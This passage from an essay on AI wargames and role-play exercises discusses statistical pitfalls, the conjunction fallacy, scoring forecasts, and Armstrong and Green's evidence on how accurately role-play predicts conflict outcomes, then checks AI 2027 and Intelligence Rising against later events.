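Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey in which they advised a leader through three crises. About 64 per cent of those with the extra weapons recommended a nuclear option at some point, compared with 33 per cent of those with only large weapons, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and no opponent retaliated. When only first choices were counted, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A team that had run only the survey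 would have been much more confident that the new weapons were dangerous.

Researchers with large datasets may also be tempted to look for more patterns. In the online games, women were less likely than men to be the first to use nuclear weapons, but this was one of six player characteristics that Reddie and Goldblum checked. Even if none of the six had any effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass the usual statistical test. After an AI exercise, organisers may make dozens of comparisons without counting them. They should write down a few comparisons before play and treat anything else they notice as an idea to test in the next game.

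An experiment with the 2029 game might compare a version in which a company hides its model with one in which it tells Washington. If the true rates of peaceful endings were 50 and 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Nobody is likely to run 180 four-hour games. A short online game could be played that many times, but it would have simpler choices and few expert players.

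The organisers could also replay only the most important moment. Dozens of separate teams would receive the note about the hidden model and write down what they would do. Half of the teams would get a version with one sentence changed. Lamparth and colleagues used a similar design with 48 teams. Several facilitators should run the sessions, without hearing how earlier teams responded.

### Why a played future feels likely

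In the 2029 game, the company hides its model, Washington finds out, the FBI raids the company, Beijing hears about it, and Chinese forces go on alert. If each of these five steps is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. People who have just played through it may find such a low figure hard to believe, because every step seemed natural.

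The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on this mistake in 1983. They had questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47 per cent for both and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

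The pattern was the same when students estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Those asked only about the flood gave an average of 2.2 per cent. Those asked about an earthquake in California causing such a flood gave 3.1 per cent, even though this description excluded floods that had other causes or began elsewhere.

A more charitable explanation is that the people who read only about the suspension or the flood may not have thought of the cause, and so their estimates were too low. A role-play can help in the same way if it reveals a route to disaster that the players had overlooked. However, it shows them one route in detail and leaves out the many futures in which something routine, such as an official returning a phone call, prevents the disaster. The essay *Burdensome Details* warns that this is how people come to believe elaborate histories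 of the future, even though each added event makes the whole story less probable.

Playing several scenarios doesn't necessarily correct the error. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found that scenario exercises led forecasters to give competing outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. Each future seemed more likely while they were thinking about it. After three AI games, for example, a player might give a 40 per cent chance to a treaty by 2030, 35 per cent to a war without a treaty, and 60 per cent to neither, for a total of 135 per cent. Dividing each by 1.35 gives about 30, 26 and 44 per cent, but this assumes that the player exaggerated all three by the same proportion. Showing the player the total and asking for new estimates is better.

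Asking for counts instead of percentages can also help. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible. Only 25 per cent made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11 per cent when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Organisers can similarly ask people to imagine 100 futures that begin like the game, then estimate in how many the FBI would raid the company, and in how many of those China would go on alert.

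### Turning play into forecasts

After the game, a player might say that governments are going to seize AI companies. Nobody can check this prediction because it has no date and "seize" could mean many things. The organisers can turn it into a question with a clear answer, such as whether a US federal agency will confirm before 1 January 2029 that it has taken control of an unreleased AI model without the developer's consent. Mellers and colleagues used questions of this kind, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

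Some ideas from a game work better as conditional forecasts. Players could estimate the chance of a government seizure if Congress requires companies to disclose their strongest models, and the chance if it doesn't. The organisers later score only the forecast whose condition came true. The two estimates may differ even if players don't expect the law to cause or prevent seizures. They may think Congress would pass it only after a disaster, which could itself make a seizure more likely.

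Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5. Their tournament scored forecasts on 199 questions over two years. Three questions are too few to show who forecasts well, so organisers of an exercise should write at least a few dozen, including some that will have answers within months.

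Players should answer the same questions before and after the game. The organisers also need a comparison group, because reading the briefing may change people's minds without any role-play. If 120 people sign up, for example, the organisers could randomly choose 60 to play in six separate games, while the other 60 read the same material and discuss it for the same length of time. Say both groups initially put the chance of a US-China treaty by 2029 at 20 per cent on average. If the average afterwards is 12 per cent among the players and 19 per cent in the comparison group, the game itself seems to have lowered the estimate by about 7 points. The organisers won't know until 2029 whether this made the players more accurate. They also need to compare whole games, not just individual players, because people at the same table influence each other.

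Some training beforehand would probably improve the estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. Mellers and colleagues compared such training with a 45-minute scenario course, which taught people to imagine a wider range of futures. Both helped, but the probability training helped more. The scenario course also warned about probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, so its success doesn't contradict Tetlock's finding. People can benefit from thinking about scenarios if they also learn how scenarios can mislead them.

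People who disagree about AI should help choose the questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets on the issues that divide them. Before an AI game, someone who expects a dangerous race and someone who doesn't could agree on ten events that would count for or against each view. This would make it harder for either to decide afterwards that the game had proved them right.

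### Whether exercises change people's minds

Researchers have published very little on how AI exercises affect players' beliefs. In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues report on a 30-person session of Age of Intelligence, the Dutch megagame about AI and ethics. Of the 28 people who answered a questionnaire, none said they had learned a lot about the subject, 11 said they had learned something, 10 a little and 7 nothing.

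More than half of the players (57 per cent) said they could already describe an ethical issue related to privacy or data handling before the game, while 36 per cent agreed that they now could. Fewer players reported gaining practical knowledge. Only 21 per cent agreed that they could now explain and justify ways to reduce AI's ethical risks, and 46 per cent disagreed.

These answers show what people thought they had learned, which may not match what they learned. There was no test before play and no comparison group, and some respondents were facilitators. The questions didn't cover how likely players thought any future was. According to HvA's *Blog 7. Evaluation MEGA project*, the team also interviewed 11 participants and was still analysing the interviews when it wrote the post.

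Intelligence Rising could provide much better evidence. CSER says that its evaluation includes surveys before and after play, and that publications from it will appear "shortly". In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also described a study of the game's effect on participants as forthcoming, but it doesn't appear to have been published by December 2026.

Without these results, it is hard to answer the charge that AI exercises persuade people more than they inform them. One of CSER's stated aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". A vivid game can do that whether or not the risks are real. The organisers, many of whom are already worried about AI, also choose the scenario and the rules.

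Players changing their minds doesn't show that they learned anything true, because a game built on false assumptions could have been just as convincing. The designers can reasonably reply that Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, and that teachers often have to make unfamiliar things vivid before students will take them seriously. Its facilitators also tell players in the debrief that they sped up AI progress. And being persuaded can make people more accurate. Someone who left a game in 2021 expecting rapid AI progress would have been closer to the truth than most forecasters were.

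Intelligence Rising's safety roll can be used to test this. Two groups that face the same odds can get opposite endings by luck, and the roll gives neither group any information about real AI. If players who see the catastrophe leave with higher estimates of AI risk than players who see the good ending, the difference is due entirely to persuasion. If estimates rise equally in both groups, the cause is something earlier in the game, and the organisers can use dated questions to find out whether it made the players better forecasters. CSER may already have the surveys needed for the first comparison.

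## How accurate role-play forecasts have been

The best evidence that acting out a conflict can improve forecasts comes from experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School and Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher. The experiments used real disputes over issues such as nurses' pay, a company takeover and a dam, but none involved AI.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers take a real conflict, change the names and write a description of no more than two pages. They add a list of three to six decisions that could end the conflict. Each player reads about their role before reading about the situation. The players then meet and negotiate, without an adjudicator or dice, until they reach a decision or run out of time, usually within about an hour. Each player writes down which decision on the list their group reached, or would have reached with more time. That answer is the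 forecast, and the researchers compare it with what the real parties did.

In one conflict, New Zealand nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. In each group, two people played managers, two played union negotiators, and one played a mediator, whom the others had to call in if they couldn't agree within half an hour. Of 22 groups, 18 chose the decision the real negotiators had reached.

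In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) reported results for five earlier cases. Role-players' decisions were right in 56 per cent of 143 forecasts, compared with 16 per cent of 172 forecasts by people who only gave an opinion. Choosing at random from the lists of possible decisions would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Armstrong calls the second group's answers "expert opinions", but in most of the cases they came from ordinary participants who role-played a different conflict in the same session.

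One of the five cases shows how strongly a role can affect a decision. Players acted as the board of the drug company Upjohn after medical scientists had unanimously recommended withdrawing its drug Panalba. None of the 83 boards withdrew it, and 76 per cent chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2 per cent chose to keep selling the drug and fight the ban. This difference is a reason to take seriously the finding from Intelligence Rising that no team delayed a dangerous system, even though many players worried about AI risk.

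### Role-players against game theorists

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-playing with forecasts by game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Green emailed 558 game theorists and received forecasts from 21. Across six conflicts, role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent, and people using unaided judgement 28 per cent. The role-players and the unaided forecasters were mostly students.

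The game theorists did best on the Panalba exercise, where 84 per cent of their forecasts were right. Nobody in that exercise played the regulators or the patients, so Armstrong and Green later excluded it. Without it, the game theorists' average fell to 28 per cent, the same as chance, and the role-players' fell to 61 per cent. Excluding it makes sense because role-play depends on opposing parties meeting. But Armstrong and Green excluded it after seeing the results, and doing so widened the gap between role-players and game theorists from 27 points to 33.

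Green (2005) added three conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. By then the researchers were calling the method simulated interaction. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
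| American football players demand 55 per cent of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's managers disagree about building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq threatens to bomb a Syrian dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
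| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The role-players were most accurate about Syria's dam on the Euphrates. Syria was filling the reservoir in 1975, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq, and 9 of 10 groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more. The role-players were least accurate about a dispute between artists and the Dutch government. Only 4 of 14 groups correctly predicted that the government would give in to the artists' demands, though that was still better than guessing.

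Role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Before talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median guess was higher for game theorists, at 50 per cent, than for role-players, at 40 per cent.

Forecasts improve further when several groups play the same conflict. The most common answer among the groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half using a different description of the situation. Someone who runs a single session can expect a wrong forecast more than a third of the time, even for disputes this simple. Most AI exercises run a scenario only once or a few times.

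### Imagining the other side and using analogies

Having one person imagine how each party sees a conflict would be much cheaper than having a group act it out. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this cheaper method on nine conflicts. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31 per cent of the time, and second-year university students were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

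Armstrong's explanation is that one person can't easily work through a series of reactions in which each party's move depends on the last. In an earlier test, 48 pairs of people read the role descriptions for two conflicts and discussed them from the parties' points of view, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who had never seen the roles. These results count against written scenarios, because their writers have to imagine every party's reactions. Wack's group at Shell did this successfully for the oil exporters, so the method can sometimes work.

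The main alternative to simulated interaction is a method called structured analogies, which Green and Armstrong (2004) describe in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. An organiser writes a description of the conflict and finds experts likely to know of similar cases. Each expert lists as many cases as possible, rates how similar each one is to the conflict, and says which of the possible decisions it suggests. The organiser then uses the outcome of the most similar case as that expert's forecast.

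A story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates how a team's own forecast can be less accurate than one based on similar projects. Kahneman was working with a small team on a new school curriculum, and the team expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked one member, an experienced curriculum developer, to think of similar projects. About 40 per cent of those teams had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

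For the eight conflicts in the table, experts using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for experts using unaided judgement. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent when an expert could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, but this is based on only 23 forecasts. In 22 forecasts, experts contradicted their own analogies and were right 25 per cent of the time. Following the analogies would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

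An expert working alone typically needed half an hour to forecast from similar past cases, while a role-play forecast used about six people for up to an hour. But in nearly a third of attempts, the expert couldn't think of a similar case, and this would probably happen more often with questions about AI. People who have negotiated arms-control inspections could help forecast talks about inspecting data centres, but nobody remembers a technology that sped up its own development. Organisers can use both methods by collecting analogies before the role-play and comparing them with what the groups decide.

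### Objections and replies

In separate commentaries in the journal that published Green's 2002 study, Ido Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. To test this, Green chose the three conflicts added in 2005, which resembled problems that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as competition for a shared resource. On these three, game theorists were right 39 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent on the earlier five, while role-players were right 63 per cent of the time.

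Armstrong had already raised a more serious problem, which is that researchers may pick past conflicts with surprising endings, making unaided opinion look worse than it is. Armstrong (2002) checked for this in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* by comparing conflicts that people found easy to predict with those they found hard. Role-play cut the error by about half in both groups.

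Green's figures still suggest that selection made the advantage look larger. On the artists, football and supermarket disputes, which Armstrong had used in the 1980s, unaided judgement was right only 11 per cent of the time on average, less than half the rate expected from guessing. A score that low usually means the real outcome was surprising, though Armstrong chose the football dispute before anyone knew how it would end. On the five conflicts that Green added, unaided judgement was right 43 per cent of the time and role-play 66 per cent. That 23-point advantage is still large, but it is about half the 44-point advantage on Armstrong's three disputes.

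Students' guesses may not be a much weaker standard of comparison than experts' guesses. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green reports that experts using unaided judgement were little better than novices, and that experts with more experience did no better than those with less. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary, the commentator George Wright suggested that experts have useful experience of real disputes but don't see its relevance until they take part in a role-play. Green had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators play the nurses' dispute. Both gave the right answer, but so did most of the student groups, so this can't show whether experience helped.

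The comparison with game theorists was also unequal because they worked alone and unpaid, spending about 40 minutes on each conflict, while the role-players worked in groups. Armstrong replied that other differences favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many role-players were students who happened to be in class. Game theorists who spent longer on a conflict were not noticeably more accurate.

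It isn't clear how much game theory the game theorists used. Students who had taken game theory courses rated the theorists' explanations of their forecasts an average of only 2.2 out of 10 for applying it. Green accepts there is no evidence that any of the theorists built a formal model. The experiments therefore compare role-play with game theorists' forecasts, but don't properly test game theory.

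The football figures may not be comparable. Armstrong says that role-playing "led to a strike" 60 per cent of the time. Green counted a game theorist's forecast as right only if it predicted a long strike, although 88 per cent of the game theorists had predicted a strike of some length. If Armstrong's 60 per cent includes short strikes, the game theorists were better at predicting whether the players would strike. Leaving out the football dispute barely changes the averages.

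Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the commentators' concerns did not threaten the conclusion, and that it would be valuable for advocates of game theory to repeat the study. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication using real conflicts. Other researchers have studied related questions, such as whether role-playing helps groups make forecasts, but that is different from testing whether players' decisions match those of real parties.

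Almost all the evidence comes from one small research circle. Armstrong supplied four of Green's first six conflicts, along with all the role-play results for them. Before reviewers assessed the 2002 paper, Armstrong promised Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. Armstrong disclosed this, and it doesn't make the results wrong. But the experiment is cheap, the reported effect is large, and more than twenty years have passed, so the lack of an independent replication is a good reason for caution.

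### Whether the results apply to AI

The experiments tested a much narrower task than most AI exercises attempt. The players had a short list of possible decisions, and the researchers usually wrote it after the conflict had ended, so they could make sure it included the actual outcome. Someone listing the ways an AI dispute might end in 2028 can't be sure of that, and if the actual outcome isn't on the list, every group will be wrong.

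The researchers also knew who the parties were. In a game about 2030, the most important company may not exist yet, or a court that nobody thought to include may decide the matter. Adding more parties doesn't necessarily solve this. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have held mock party conventions, in which they represent states and interests and choose a presidential candidate. By 1984 they had picked the real nominee 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times. Armstrong concludes that role-play offered no advantage in this case, and recommends it mainly for conflicts between two parties.

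Each experiment also covered a single decision that the parties were about to make, whereas an AI scenario involves many decisions over several years. If a role-play has an independent 62 per cent chance of predicting each decision correctly, it will get four in a row right only 15 per cent of the time. A mistake about the first decision may also make the later predictions irrelevant.

Technology makes accurate forecasting even harder, because in an AI game the facilitator or the rules have to decide whether a system is safe. Armstrong and Green's experiments provide no evidence that facilitators do this accurately.

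The method should transfer best to an imminent dispute between a few known parties. Suppose a regulator asks a company to delay a model's release by 60 days, and the company has to answer by Friday. The organisers could list likely responses, such as a full delay, a shorter delay, a limited release and a refusal, along with a "something else" option. People who know both sides would check the list. Ten separate groups would then role-play the negotiation, and the organisers would record the results before Friday.

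If six of ten groups agreed on a shorter delay, Armstrong would treat that as a 60 per cent chance. Eight conflicts are too few to show whether such percentages are reliable, so it would be safer to treat the shorter delay as the most likely outcome than to rely on the exact figure. A game that meets the five conditions for choosing role-play may still be unsuitable for forecasting if it has many parties and runs to 2035.

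### Exercises compared with later events

Armstrong's forecast of the 1982 football strike is a well-documented success. The players' union was demanding 55 per cent of the clubs' revenue, and an insurance company was selling cover based on a much lower estimate of the strike risk. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* published Armstrong's prediction on 8 July, well before the strike began, which rules out hindsight. The argument about the length of the strike does affect the comparison with game theorists.

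In 1972, students at the mock convention chose Edward Kennedy as the Democratic candidate, but the party nominated George McGovern. The mock conventions' record is particularly useful because students had to name one person before each real convention, so their failures are as easy to count as their successes.

AI exercises have rarely made predictions that precise. Intelligence Rising deliberately assumed fast AI progress, and that pace proved surprisingly accurate. But the designers chose it before play began, so its accuracy isn't evidence that role-play can forecast technology. They deserve some credit for making players take rapid progress seriously, but less than if they had predicted it, because the pace wasn't their best estimate.

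The game's forecasts were wrong about which companies would matter. The game neglected start-ups, and good play couldn't have corrected this because nobody had the role of OpenAI. Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos model in 2026 is also a partial counterexample to the game's finding that teams don't delay advanced systems for safety's sake. But Mythos was less powerful than the game's top-level AI, so the finding could still hold for more powerful systems.

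### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gives dates. Several of its authors expected events to move more slowly than it describes. The table compares some of its claims with the record up to December 2026.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2025, AI agents score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | The best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent | Too early |
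| By the end of 2026, AI doubles the pace at which the leading company improves its algorithms | METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mostly because of AI | Close |
| By late 2026, China's best AI researchers work in one state-led group | China's leading developers are still separate companies | Wrong so far |
| In early 2027, China steals the leading company's model, and AI becomes better at programming than the best people | | Not yet due |

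In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group was grading its own predictions, but it did report that the scenario had run ahead of events. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive about a year later.

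Progress then accelerated in 2026, as METR's estimate shows. That estimate isn't quite comparable with the scenario, because METR compared the improvement in Anthropic's models with an earlier period, when AI was already helping with some research, while *AI 2027* compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI's help. Still, the scenario was much closer to the real pace than forecasts of little change. By November, the group again expected AI that can replace the best researchers to arrive in 2027.

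Even a perfect record so far would be little evidence of how accurate role-play is, because the authors got their dates mainly from trends and their own judgement. They used the exercises mostly to explore how governments and companies might behave, and the most important of those decisions come in 2027 or later. It will then be possible to check, for example, whether an American government that learns of a stolen model responds as the scenario describes. One early political prediction, the merger of Chinese research, has not come true.

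### Counting the misses

People tend to remember an exercise when something similar happens later. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, whose executives role-played their competitors before a change in the market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the result. This hurt the company, and a manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". But executives who had ignored a role-play that turned out to be wrong would have had no reason to mention it to a researcher.

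The same caution applies to RAND's Robot Insurgency, which anticipated attacks by AI agents a few months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone judging RAND's foresight would have to check all the scenarios in the series and count the details in this one that did not occur, such as the deaths in Los Angeles and the seizure of factories.

Chance alone can produce an impressive list of successes. If 100 exercises each include ten striking events, and each event has a 5 per cent chance of happening, about 50 of the 1,000 events will come true. Organisers who want credit for forecasting should therefore write down dated forecasts as soon as play ends and leave the list with someone who was not involved in the game. That person can later publish the result for every item, including those from forgotten sessions.
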